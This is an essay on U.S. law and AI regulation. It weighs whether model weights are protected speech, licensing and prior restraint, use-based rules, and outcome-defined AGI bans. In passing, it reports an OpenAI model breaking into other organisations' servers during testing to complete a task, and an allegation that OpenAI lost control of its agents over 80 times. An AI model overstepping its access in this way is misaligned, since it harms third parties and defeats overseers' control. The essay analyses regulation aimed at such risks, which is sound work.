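The Act restricts data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing materials such as plutonium, and using those materials to generate energy, unless the government has declassified it. Nobody may disclose restricted data if they have reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

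The government invoked that rule in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin. Howard Morland had written an article for the magazine *The Progressive* on how a hydrogen bomb works. The defendants argued that all the information in it was already public. The government replied that some of it wasn't, and that even public facts could become secret once somebody put them together.

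Judge Robert Warren drew much the same distinction between knowing and doing that supporters of AI regulation draw. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because making the weapon takes large-scale industry and a team of skilled scientists. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote. But he barred publication of the technical parts. He thought that they might help a medium-sized country get the bomb sooner, and that a nuclear war, unlike a mistaken ban on an article, could not be undone.

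The government dropped its case after other publications printed the information, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November 1979, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. No higher court decided whether the ban on publishing it had been constitutional.

The case gives some support to Andreessen's fear that officials would classify mathematics, since a judge did stop a private citizen from publishing conclusions he had drawn himself. It also shows that knowledge is much harder to control than machinery. To stop one article, the government had to persuade the judge that publication threatened grave, direct, immediate and irreparable harm, and the secret got out within months. Reactor licensing has gone on for decades without comparable difficulties.

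The same split appears in current proposals on AI. Scher's treaty would ban training runs above a certain amount of computation and monitor medium-sized ones. It would also restrict AI research, because better algorithms could otherwise make up for the missing chips. The argument that a training run is an act supports the limits on training, but it supports the limits on research only where research means running experiments. A researcher who writes down a better algorithm has not run anything, and a ban on publishing it would look much like the order against *The Progressive*. Scher concedes that checking compliance with the research restrictions is one of the plan's weak points.

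### What else a rule needs

Being an act makes something eligible for regulation but does not by itself justify regulating it. Adding up a shopping bill on a phone is an act, with a date, a place and an operator, and nobody wants the government to license it. Regulation is justified only when there is also a risk to other people, an actor the legislature can identify, and a boundary that people can apply in practice.

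The case for regulating training is weakest on risk. A reactor is dangerous while it runs, but most of the danger from a training run comes later, when somebody uses the model. A rule about training therefore regulates a precursor to harm, and its supporters have to show that training leads to serious harm often enough to justify the burden.

Those who would treat a training run as an act have some evidence. OpenAI's model broke into other organisations' systems during internal testing, so a rule that took effect only on release would have come too late to prevent it. Training can also involve running the model as an agent, because a developer who rewards a model for completing tasks has to let it attempt them, sometimes with real tools. But this evidence concerns certain abilities in certain models, and many large runs could produce none of them. Sastry and colleagues, who favour governing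 computing power, would use controls on it only for risks that justify stepping in before any harm occurs, and would exempt small-scale and non-AI computing.

Identifying the actor is much easier, at least for now. In the worked example, one company ordered the run, and there is a record of the $139 million bill. It would be harder if thousands of volunteers in different countries pooled their machines, or if a second company retrained the model afterwards. Knowing who trained a model doesn't settle who is responsible if it breaks into a computer a year later.

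A law could set its boundary by counting operations, which is far easier than defining "dangerous research". Sastry and colleagues describe computing power as easy to measure, report and verify. A precise threshold could still miss some dangerous models, because, as they acknowledge, a specialised model could be dangerous after much less computation than the largest systems need.

A rule could meet all three conditions and still fail in an American court, as printing shows. Running a press is an act. A large printing works has an owner, an address and an electricity bill, and what it prints can ruin an innocent person's reputation. Yet a state that required licenses for presses above a certain size would almost certainly lose in court. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that publishers used. The tax fell on physical supplies, and an exemption for the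 first $100,000 worth each year spared smaller papers. The Court objected that the tax singled out the press and that the exemption left a handful of large newspapers to pay nearly all of it.

Printers still have to follow fire codes and pay ordinary taxes, because those rules apply to everybody. A cap on the electricity that any data centre may use would treat a training run in the same way. A permit that only developers of large language models need is more open to legal challenge, because it singles out one activity and a few big companies within it. Judges have upheld rules that govern what software does when it runs, so they might compare such a permit to a reactor licence. They would be more likely to compare it to the Minnesota tax if they thought the weights, or the text a model generates, were the developer's speech.

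## The case that models are protected speech

American courts have not settled whether a model's weights are speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) calls the question unclear. People who think weights are speech usually start with a few 1990s cases in which programmers sued for the right to publish encryption software.

### The encryption cases

Source code is the form in which people write a program, in a language such as C. Anyone who has done a little programming can read a line like `total = total + tax;`. A program called a compiler then translates the source code into object code, the ones and zeros that a chip acts on. On most Intel chips, for example, 00000001 11011000 is an instruction to add one stored number to another. As IT Law Wiki's *Source program* explains, people can print and study source code like any other document but find object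 code very hard to understand.

Daniel Bernstein was a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley when he devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He wanted to publish a paper about it and its source code, and to discuss both with other researchers. Federal rules classed strong encryption software as a munition, so nobody could export it without a licence, and posting it on the internet could count as exporting it. The State Department refused him permission to publish either the paper or the code, and he sued in February 1995.

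Judge Marilyn Hall Patel mostly agreed with Bernstein. In April 1996 she held that source code is speech, seeing no meaningful difference between a programming language and German or French. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supported Bernstein, this was the first such ruling by an American court (EFF 1996). That December she ruled that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The government had just moved regulation of civilian encryption to the Commerce Department, so Bernstein challenged the new rules too, and she struck them down in August 1997. She even regarded object code as a protected language, because it still contains the text of the source program.

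In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld her decision by two votes to one, on narrower grounds. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. She expressly declined to decide whether object code was protected. The government argued that it was regulating only what the software did. Fletcher replied that programmers also write source code for people to read, and that it didn't lose its protection because a machine could use it too.

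The panel found the licensing scheme unconstitutional because it required scientists to get permission before publishing, gave officials almost unlimited discretion and lacked procedural safeguards. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. If an application reached the president, there was no deadline for a decision, and no court could review the result.

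The majority in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* was fragile. Judge Nelson dissented because he thought the basic function of encryption source code was to control computers. Judge Myron Bright voted with Fletcher but, according to Internet Library, saw merit in the dissent and suggested that the case might be suitable for the Supreme Court.

In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit voted to rehear Bernstein's case before a larger group of judges. The order by Chief Judge Hug (1999) withdrew the panel's opinion, which is the best-known authority for the slogan "code is speech". A withdrawn opinion binds no court, although judges elsewhere may still find its reasoning persuasive. The government then loosened its encryption export rules, and the appeals court sent the case back to Patel, the trial judge. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*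 records that in 2003 she ruled for the government because Bernstein no longer had standing, meaning a concrete injury that entitled him to sue.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is a better precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. The export rules would have let him send the same code abroad in a printed book. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. But it said judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's interest in restricting it, and it chose intermediate scrutiny. The court didn't decide whether the rules would pass that test, and returned the case to the lower court because the government had changed them.

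Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, posted a program that removed the copy protection from DVDs, and film studios sued him under a federal law against distributing such tools. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that the program was speech. It still upheld an order forbidding Corley to post the program or link to it, because the law was aimed at what the program did and burdened expression only incidentally.

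So a court can call code speech and still let the government stop its publication. The government used export controls again in June 2026, against access to Anthropic's finished models, but that order did not concern source code that people write for each other. Anyone who wants protection for weights has to explain why a file that nobody wrote by hand or can read should be treated like Snuffle.

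### Weights as curated speech

In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024), Paradis, a lawyer who teaches at Columbia, points out that people lump together as code two things that computer scientists distinguish: algorithms, which are instructions, and the data on which a computer carries them out. Courts have usually let governments restrict instructions, such as those for evading tax or making illegal drugs, under the O'Brien test, which is fairly easy for governments to meet. But Paradis argues that weights are data, and that a language model's weights encode an enormous body of speech.

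He adds that engineers choose which sources go into that body of speech and how much each should count, so that the model represents the world as they want it to. Copyright law already protects a compilation for the compiler's choices, even when nobody owns the individual items. Paradis concludes that a model made by curating speech should have at least as much protection as the speech and the curating have separately. A law aimed at the size, design or distribution of language models would then face strict scrutiny. He doesn't extend this claim to models of protein folding or the game of Go, which he assumes get whatever protection scientific data gets.

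Much of this argument depends on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas had restricted how large social media companies could remove or demote users' posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but a majority explained that a company engages in expression when it curates a collection of other people's speech. It made no difference that the companies used algorithms to sort billions of posts. Paradis sees no principled reason to treat the curation of a training set differently.

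He also gives examples of how curation shapes a model's answers. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer political questions very differently from one trained on MSNBC transcripts. Chinese officials audit models' training data and answers, and developers there remove forbidden material before training. A government would be unlikely to do this if a model's contents carried no ideas. *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), from the free-market policy group TechFreedom, extends the argument from *Moody* to a developer's choice of guardrails and of the values it trains a model to follow.

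This argument is persuasive for some laws. If a state ordered developers to remove books about slavery from their training data, it would be controlling an editorial choice, and a court should treat the order that way. A duty only to disclose the data is a harder case, and xAI has challenged one in court in California. But a duty to secure the weights, or to test whether a model can break into computers, doesn't control which texts developers include.

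*Moody* also differs from model training in a way that Paradis doesn't fully address. Facebook users see the posts the company has selected, but chatbot users don't see the training texts, most of which aren't stored in the model. Meta's largest Llama model of 2024 has 405 billion weights, which fill 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. Its training data came to about 15 trillion word fragments, or roughly 60 terabytes of text, which is some 75 times the size of the weights. Models can reproduce some passages word for word, but the weights mainly hold patterns that are useful for prediction. A compiler's right to publish a collection of essays doesn't obviously extend to a model built from statistical patterns in those essays.

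A model's weights encode both what it learned from text and skills it learned through rewards, such as a reward for getting a program to work. A developer may not have known that its model could exploit a flaw in a server, so it would be odd to say that this ability expresses the developer's editorial judgement.

The largest gap in Paradis's argument is its last step, from the claim that models are speech to the claim that limits on them face strict scrutiny. In *Moody*, the majority said it didn't need to choose between strict and intermediate scrutiny because the Texas law would fail either. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, questioned in a separate opinion whether a company that handed moderation over to an AI tool would still be making its own expressive choice. Many laws that restrict speech face only intermediate scrutiny because they apply regardless of its message.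 Paradis compares a limit on a model's size with a limit on the resolution of an image or the tone of a piece of music. But a limit on a concert's volume also affects the music, and it doesn't face strict scrutiny.

### Weights as instructions to a machine

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, had reached the opposite conclusion three months before Paradis, in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024). He argues that the encryption cases protected source code because people use it to communicate. He thinks weights serve mainly to make a machine perform inference. A programmer can quickly follow a few lines of Python, but even an expert sees a meaningless list of numbers in a small model's weights. He therefore compares weights with object code, which the Ninth Circuit panel had been careful not to call speech.

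But researchers do send one another weights and learn from them, which might seem to bring weights back within the reasoning of *Junger*. Rozenshtein answers with an example that the legal scholar Orin Kerr devised to criticise that decision. The best way to explain how a new padlock works may be to hand it over and let the other person take it apart. By the logic of *Junger*, the padlock is then an expressive means of exchanging information about padlocks. Kerr observed that the same logic applies to everything else, and that robbing a bank would be an excellent way to teach someone how to rob one. If conveying information in this way were enough to make something speech, no conduct would fall outside the First Amendment.

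Kerr's padlock example defeats the claim that weights are speech because people can learn about weights by examining them. It doesn't answer Paradis, who says that weights carry information about the world, taken from what people have written. Unlike a padlock, a language model can produce opinions about the French Revolution on request.

Paradis responds to the point about unreadable numbers by arguing that nearly all electronic speech is unreadable until a machine decodes it, including the pits on a CD and the pulses of light in a fibre-optic cable. Nobody can see a face by looking at the data in a digital photograph's file, but a state that banned the file would be banning the photograph. He also argues that expression doesn't need a clear meaning to be protected, since the First Amendment covers instrumental music. And it can't matter much that a machine did the encoding if *Moody* protects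 a company that curates by algorithm.

This defeats any simple rule that speech must be readable in its raw form, but it leaves open whether weights resemble a photograph. A music player turns a given file into the same song for everyone, and someone intended that song to be heard, whereas weights produce new text for each request. That text may contradict what they produced a minute earlier, and possibly nobody intended it. Paradis acknowledges that models abstract their data far more than ordinary compression does and generally don't convey distinct ideas as a sentence does. He says existing doctrine gives no reason why either fact should matter, but that shows only that no court has had to decide the point.

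A video game is a better comparison than a photograph because, like a model, it responds to its user. The Supreme Court held in 2011 that video games are protected speech. But people design a game's characters, scenes and rules, and can usually predict what a player who opens a given door will see. A model's developers are much less able to predict what it will write.

Rozenshtein calls weights instructions, but a separate program supplies most of the instructions and multiplies the weights by other numbers. In that respect the weights are closer to data, as Paradis describes them. Rozenshtein also admits that code lies on a spectrum from speech to function, with no clear line between them, yet he places weights "comfortably on the non-speech side". He does not justify the test behind that placement, which is communication between people, even though a great deal of protected expression reaches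 its audience only through a machine.

Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Rozenshtein offer such a reason in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*. They argue that a safety law restricts the transfer of weights because of the dangerous things weights make possible, regardless of any ideas the weights might express. Courts have repeatedly upheld such restrictions even on source code, which is far more expressive than weights. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) also concludes that weights shouldn't get First Amendment protection.

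The argument from purpose is stronger than the argument from unreadability, because it can succeed even if Paradis is right about what weights contain. On the narrower question of whether weights are speech, Rozenshtein is more persuasive about a model's ability to act on computers, and Paradis has a fair case where a law interferes with the views a model presents. The same file contains both that ability and those views, so a court may well avoid giving a single answer.

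### Burdens on the means of expression

A developer might not need to show that weights are speech. In *Minneapolis Star & Tribune Co. v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue*, the Supreme Court held that Minnesota's tax on ink violated the First Amendment, even though ink isn't speech and the Court found no sign that legislators wanted to punish the newspaper company for what it printed. A government that can single out the materials of publishing for special burdens can use those burdens to threaten publishers.

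Rozenshtein accepts a version of this argument. He thinks the object code of a video game isn't itself protected, but a state still couldn't ban the game, because people have a right to play it. In the same way, restricting weights might violate the rights of people who want to use the model. He thinks this problem is limited, since most people use models that run on a company's servers and never need the weights. That is a good defense of a ban on publishing weights, as long as comparable models remain available online, but it doesn't help a government that wants to stop a company from training or running the model.

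The ink argument has limits. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), New York authorities wanted to close an adult bookshop because customers were using it for prostitution. The Supreme Court saw no First Amendment problem, even though closing the shop would stop it selling books. It explained that courts apply First Amendment scrutiny to a rule if it responds to conduct with a significant expressive element, or if it singles out people engaged in expression, as the ink tax did. A rule that does neither gets no such scrutiny, even if it burdens a bookseller.

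A law on AI models could resemble either case. SB 1047 would have applied to any sufficiently large and expensive model, whether it wrote essays or designed proteins, and its stated concern was critical harms, so it looks like the rule in *Arcara*. But the developers that reach such thresholds mostly make language models, and there are only a few of them, just as a handful of newspapers paid most of the ink tax. A legislature could improve the law's chances in court by defining the covered models by their dangerous abilities, without mentioning language or chatbots.

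In 2026 Dean Ball called for developers and users to bring lawsuits to establish constitutional protection for creating and using models. Ball is a former White House adviser on AI, and by July he was head of strategic futures at OpenAI, according to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026). OpenAI would benefit a good deal from such protection.

The right that Ball has in mind is broader than the one in the encryption cases. Bernstein, Junger and Corley all wanted to publish something. A company that keeps its weights secret isn't using them to communicate with anyone, so it can't easily use the argument that programmers communicate through code. It would do better to argue that training is a step towards producing speech, as buying ink is, and that its customers have a right to receive or create what the model writes. That argument depends on whether the model's answers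 are speech, which is a separate question from whether the weights are.

Some writers, including the lawyer Preston Byrne, skip these distinctions and say that models are speech. Mowshowitz (2026) replies to Byrne in *The Once and Future Fable 5* that the law regulates a great deal of speech.

### The test a law would face

Two rulings on software suggest that a developer could lose before a court reached intermediate scrutiny. The first, *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000), concerned a program called Recurrence that issued signals to buy and sell currency futures. Its makers told customers to follow the signals without second-guessing them. Federal law required trading advisers to register, and the makers hadn't. The Second Circuit held that applying the requirement to a program sold in this way did not unconstitutionally restrain speech. The court reasoned that the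 signals were like commands to a machine because they were meant to cause trades without engaging the customer's mind.

This reasoning fits an AI agent well, since nobody has to read its commands or be convinced by them. It fits a chatbot poorly, because the user reads the answer and decides what to do. The Second Circuit limited *Vartuli* a year later in *Corley*, saying that instructions to a computer are never protected as such, but that the same code may be protected when one programmer uses it to communicate with another. A developer who publishes weights for other researchers could rely on that exception, but would then have to answer Kerr's padlock comparison.

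The other ruling, *Rigby v. Jennings* (2022), concerns something closer to publishing model weights. Delaware had banned distributing computer files that can program a 3D printer to make a gun. A federal judge refused to block that ban under the First Amendment, though she blocked other parts of the state's law on homemade guns under the Second. She regarded the banned files as functional. This was a preliminary ruling by a trial court, so it doesn't bind other judges. It also concerned files with one obvious use, whereas people use the same weights to write poems, check contracts and break into servers.

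Judges may soon have a newer case to work from, a challenge in the Eighth Circuit to a Minnesota law on AI tools that make fake nude images. The law imposes strict liability, and Kosseff (2026), in *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment*, thinks the court may settle what mental state an AI company must have to be liable. But the dispute is about what a tool produces, and the court could decide it without mentioning weights.

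Suppose a court decides that weights are speech, and Congress has banned the publication of weights for any model that can break into well-defended computers on its own. Under strict scrutiny, the government would have little trouble showing a compelling interest, but it would find it harder to show that no less restrictive rule would work. The developer might offer to delay publication while software companies fixed the flaws that the model could find, or to remove its hacking skills first. The government would reply that other people can retrain published weights to restore such skills, and that nobody can recall the weights once they are published. The result would probably depend on technical evidence about how well those alternatives work.

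Under intermediate scrutiny the government wouldn't have to rule out every alternative. The film studios met a similar test in *Corley*, where the danger was only piracy, so a government trying to protect hospitals and power stations would have a good chance of meeting it. A ban on publishing any model above a certain size, dangerous or not, would be harder to defend because it would cover much more than the threat required.

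Paradis acknowledges that strict scrutiny doesn't always defeat a law when national security is at stake. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful ways of settling disputes. In January 2025 it upheld a law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. In the TikTok case, the Court assumed, without deciding, that the law burdened speech, and applied intermediate scrutiny because Congress was worried about a foreign government collecting Americans' data. A court could do the same with a law on model weights, without deciding whether weights are speech. But Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the government only a narrow path to regulating models with public weights.

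### Safeguards for a licensing scheme

A law that requires permission before publication also raises the problem of prior restraint. The leading case on how such a law may work is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without submitting it, and the state convicted him even though it agreed that the board would have approved the film. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the procedure lacked three safeguards. The table shows how these safeguards would apply to an imaginary agency that licenses the publication of weights.

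| What *Freedman* requires | Maryland's procedure | What the AI agency would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| The censor goes to court and proves that the material is unprotected | The cinema had to appeal and argue for the film | Sue the developer and prove that publication may be stopped |
| Any restraint before a court ruling is brief and has a fixed limit | A rejected film stayed off the screen for as long as the appeal took | Finish its tests by a deadline, then issue the licence or sue |
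| The court decides promptly | Nothing guaranteed a prompt decision | Have access to a fast procedure, which Congress would need to create |

Fletcher applied these rules to encryption in *Bernstein*. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*, she wrote that a licensing system for expression may delay speech only for a specified brief period, and that the censor must prove the need for suppression in a speedy court case.

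These rules would be difficult to apply to AI. A censor can watch a film in two hours, but testers may need weeks to find out what a model can do, and a developer can slow them down by giving them poor access. In 1968 the Supreme Court rejected a Chicago film ordinance under which 50 to 57 days could pass before the city went to court. An AI agency that wanted three months for testing would have to explain why AI models justify a longer delay.

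The burden of proof is an even bigger difficulty. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines a licensing system under which developers would need approval to train a model, publish its weights or offer access to it. Its examples are aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors, where a company has to demonstrate safety before it gets permission. *Freedman* puts the burden on the government, so people may see a film even when there is doubt about it.

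Mark and Scher don't think this would prevent regulation. They expect courts to protect the algorithms used in training, which engineers write and discuss, but probably not the weights. They argue that if courts do protect models, licensing would count as an administrative prior restraint, which is permissible with proper procedures. A scheme for classifying AI research would, they think, be much harder to defend, because the government would need to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety, as it had to in the *Progressive* case. A later version of the paper, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, likewise concludes that some protection for algorithms or outputs "does not foreclose regulation".

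Their distinction between licensing and classification is sound, but they take the burden of proof too lightly. If a court treated weights like films, an agency could not refuse a licence merely because the developer had failed to prove the model safe. The agency would have to produce evidence of danger. That may be possible for hacking ability, which testers can measure by giving a model systems to attack. Evidence would be much harder to produce for the concern that a model might behave badly in untested circumstances.

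*Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) offers the best way around this problem. Chicago required a permit for park events with more than 50 people, and campaigners for legal marijuana argued that the scheme needed the *Freedman* safeguards. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the park authority wasn't judging what anyone planned to say. A permit system that ignores content needs only clear standards for officials to follow and a way to challenge their decisions in court.

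An AI licence could perhaps qualify if the agency looked only at whether a model can carry out a break-in. It probably wouldn't qualify if the agency also tested whether a chatbot would explain how to make a nerve agent, since officials would be judging the content of an answer. Most proposals for testing dangerous models include both kinds of test. A cautious legislature might put the two kinds in separate parts of the statute, so that a court could strike down one and leave the other.

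Vagle proposes that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections whether or not weights are speech. Deadlines, published standards and access to a court would have little downside and would guard against the possibility that weights are speech. Developers would want them anyway, and they would avoid the defects that Fletcher found in the encryption rules. Requiring the government to prove danger in every case would have a much larger downside, because it would allow a model's release when the evidence is unclear. A legislature that thinks weights are not speech has a real reason to resist that requirement.

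The current American system seems to lack even the less demanding protections. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) describes a de facto licensing system for AI models under the Trump administration. As of mid-October, the administration had not published the framework behind it, and outsiders did not know which models it covered. If developers need approval under that system before publishing weights, a judge who followed *Bernstein* would want to know what standard officials were applying, and so far the public can't find out.

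## The case for regulating only harmful uses

A licensing agency has to judge a model before anyone has misused it. People who favor regulating only harmful uses would avoid that problem by leaving developers alone and pursuing whoever does harm with a model.

Supporters of regulating only harmful uses argue that the same model can serve many purposes. It can write a tenant's letter to a landlord or a fraudster's letter to a pensioner. An inspector could not tell from the weights which letter it would write, but a prosecutor who has the letter, the victim and the bank transfer can easily identify the fraud. Supporters add that most of these harms are already illegal. Fraud is a crime whoever drafts the letter, people hurt by someone's carelessness can sue, and Congress outlawed breaking into computers in the 1980s. In their view, a rule on development adds costs for every developer, and so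 for every customer, because of what a small minority might do.

### Casado's objection and Newsom's veto

Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, helped lead the campaign against California's SB 1047. In December 2024 he called it the worst of the many AI bills then circulating because it made developers liable, which he likened to policing people who write software. According to Fortune, he said this was "maybe" worth doing for AI, but called it "a paradigmatic shift that is divergent from 30 to 40 years of policy".

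Casado has a point about the history. If an embezzler keeps false accounts in a spreadsheet, nobody sues the company that made the spreadsheet program. But that custom developed around software that mostly did what its users told it to. When OpenAI's model, during testing, did something like breaking into another company's servers to finish a task, there was no malicious user to prosecute, because the staff wanted a test score. Someone who would regulate only uses could count the test as a use, but the rule would then apply to the developer before release, which is much of what Casado objected to.

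Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley who appeared alongside him, complained instead that legislators were rushing. She counted 120 federal AI proposals in a year and 600 more in 45 states. Her proposal goes beyond regulating uses, because it includes more openness about how developers design and build models.

Governor Gavin Newsom gave the view its best-known official support when he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that the bill would have applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, without considering whether the system was deployed in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He also thought that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

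The setting matters a great deal for a model that screens job applicants or reads X-rays, but it is a poorer guide to the danger of a model that can leave the setting where its developer put it. Newsom also wrote in the same message that California couldn't afford to wait for a major catastrophe before acting. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

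### Harms that come too late for a remedy

Suing people after the event works as a deterrent only if they can pay. Suppose a developer's model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $5 billion a year. If the developer is worth $500 billion, it can't lose more than that in court, so its own expected loss is

$$0.001 \times \$500 \text{ billion} = \$500 \text{ million}.$$

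Suppose a precaution cost $1 billion a year and removed the risk. It would be well worth the cost to the public but not to the shareholders. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and it arises whenever the possible damage exceeds what the company owns.

The law often requires people to insure themselves against the harm they might cause, as drivers must. But no payment can compensate people who have died, and insurance may not cover the worst AI accidents. Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic one, according to a suit against the company and its rivals, Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

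For some dangers, legislatures use precursor rules, which punish risky conduct even when it causes no harm. A drunk driver who gets home safely has still committed a crime, and so has an unlicensed surgeon whose patient recovers. Many American states also punish reckless endangerment, which means knowingly putting someone at serious risk of death or injury.

Possession offences are a more useful comparison because they treat some objects more strictly than others. To convict someone for possessing a crowbar, a prosecutor generally has to prove that they meant to use it for burglary. A person who keeps a listed pathogen without registering it can be guilty even if they never meant to misuse it. Crowbars have plenty of innocent uses and can do only limited damage. A powerful AI model has even more innocent uses, but its worst uses may be closer to those of the pathogen, so neither precedent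 fits it well.

Cars are a better comparison. They are useful to nearly everyone, and most drivers never injure anybody. Legislatures punish dangerous driving, and they also require licences, insurance and working brakes. So a government can regulate both a harmful use and the steps that lead to it.

The rules for drivers rest on a century of accident statistics, though, and AI has nothing comparable. The best figure so far comes from a suit that Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, filed against OpenAI in November 2026. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is strong evidence for a rule about how developers test models with their safeguards removed, but much weaker evidence for a rule about training large models in general,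 and nobody can calculate the chance of a catastrophe from it.

### Hernandez on bans defined by outcome

A rule against a precursor to harm has to define that precursor. Some campaigners want to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or exceeds people at most intellectual work, and define it as any AI that could lead to human extinction. In *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome* (2025), the lawyer Katalina Hernandez argues that this definition is useless in law because nobody can be sure a system meets it until the disaster has happened, when no one would be left to enforce the ban.

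This claim is slightly overstated, because "could lead to" describes a risk, and courts judge risks whenever they try someone for reckless endangerment. But when such a case involves a loaded gun, the jurors know what the gun can do. Experts disagree about what a model that hasn't been trained yet will be able to do, so a judge asked whether it could end humanity would have very little evidence to use.

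Hernandez also expects companies to exploit any vagueness. She says ordinary criminal law can tolerate vague terms because society survives an occasional mistake between murder and manslaughter, and because the threat of prison deters people from going near the limits of what is legal. She thinks an AGI ban would more probably resemble the European Union's AI Act, which relies mainly on fines and prohibits companies from selling or using certain systems but not from building them internally. Companies would then treat the ban as they treat tax law, complying with the text while avoiding perhaps 80 per cent of what it was meant to achieve.

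Her remedy is to ban measurable precursors and make liability strict, so that a company can't escape liability by showing good intentions. She gives three legal examples, but only the export rule both bans a measurable precursor and imposes strict liability. The table adds ordinary negligence for comparison.

| Rule | Does it need harm first? | Does it need fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Yes | Yes |
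| EU liability for defective products | Yes | No |
| EU duty to secure personal data | No | Yes, because only inadequate security breaks the rule |
| US export licensing, civil penalties | No | No |

A legislature could adopt either a precursor rule or strict liability without the other. A precursor rule helps when harm would be irreversible, while strict liability helps when outsiders can't find out how careful a company was.

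Hernandez cites nuclear controls as a model of precision, with their limits of 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. These limits have a more modest role than she suggests. International inspectors treat the first two amounts as possibly enough for a bomb, and the missile figures come from a voluntary agreement among exporting countries. Still, officials can use them to know what to look for. She mentions AI equivalents only as illustrations, such as a system's ability to copy itself without help, acquire resources on a large scale, or deceive people systematically.

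One reader of Hernandez's post doubted that many people propose bans defined by outcome, since most proposals he had seen limited computing power or the number of chips a person may own. She agreed that she had put her claim too broadly and said she had campaigners in mind. Another reader asked why a slogan should be as precise as a statute, pointing out that the 1994 American ban on assault weapons had a simple name and left the details to the text. She replied that campaigners need to be able to answer a legislator who asks for those details.

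Another reader made a more damaging reply about the same ban. The ban listed models, features and magazine sizes precisely, but the reader argued that much of the list concerned a gun's appearance, while more powerful hunting rifles stayed legal, which suggests that a rule can be precise about the wrong thing. He would rather persuade the leaders of the United States and China to forbid a list of dangerous steps, along with any new route to superintelligence not on the list. Hernandez thought a ban would fail this way, because companies' lawyers would look for loopholes in whatever the leaders signed.

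A lawyer working in Tokyo offered the best answer to Hernandez's point about loopholes. He wrote that Japan's tax authority deliberately draws ambiguous lines and penalises companies that follow the letter of the law while defeating its purpose. It also publishes answers to companies' questions, but won't be bound by them if someone exploits a gap in bad faith. Hernandez also worried that companies would move their riskiest work to a more lenient country. The lawyer replied that any treaty has this problem, whether its lines are sharp or vague.

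The Japanese approach depends on companies trusting officials not to abuse their discretion. It would also be vulnerable to challenge in an American court if the judge regarded models as speech, since officials' almost unlimited discretion was one reason the court struck down the encryption rules in *Bernstein*. Hernandez's advice is therefore sounder for the United States than for Japan.

Her argument also counts against regulating only uses, at least for the worst harms. A law that applies only after someone has released a deadly virus acts too late, as a ban defined by extinction would, though on a smaller scale. The delay hardly matters for fraud or a defamatory article, because the victim can still recover money and the culprit can still go to prison. Her capability thresholds also have a gap. A ban on a capability can stop a model's release, though it often can't stop the test in which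 the model first shows that capability.

### Fault and strict liability in Minnesota

Minnesota has tried strict liability on a much smaller problem, AI tools that turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. Its law took effect on August 1, 2026, after passing the state Senate unanimously and the House with one dissenting vote. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota AI Nudification Ban* (2026) explains that the law bars website operators, software developers and others from letting users generate such images. The law covers realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate body part not shown in the original photo. Victims can sue for damages. The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 each time a company allows someone to use its service this way, according to Kosseff.

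Much depends on the mental state. Suppose people send an image tool 100,000 forbidden requests in a year. The company's filter stops 99.9 per cent of them, so 100 images get through.

- Under strict liability, the maximum penalty is $100 \times \$500{,}000 = \$50$ million.
- Under a negligence rule, the company owes nothing if its filter was as good as a careful company would have built.
- Under a rule that requires knowledge, it owes nothing unless it knew that its tool was making these images and let it carry on.
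- Under a rule that requires purpose, only the makers of tools intended for undressing people have much to fear.

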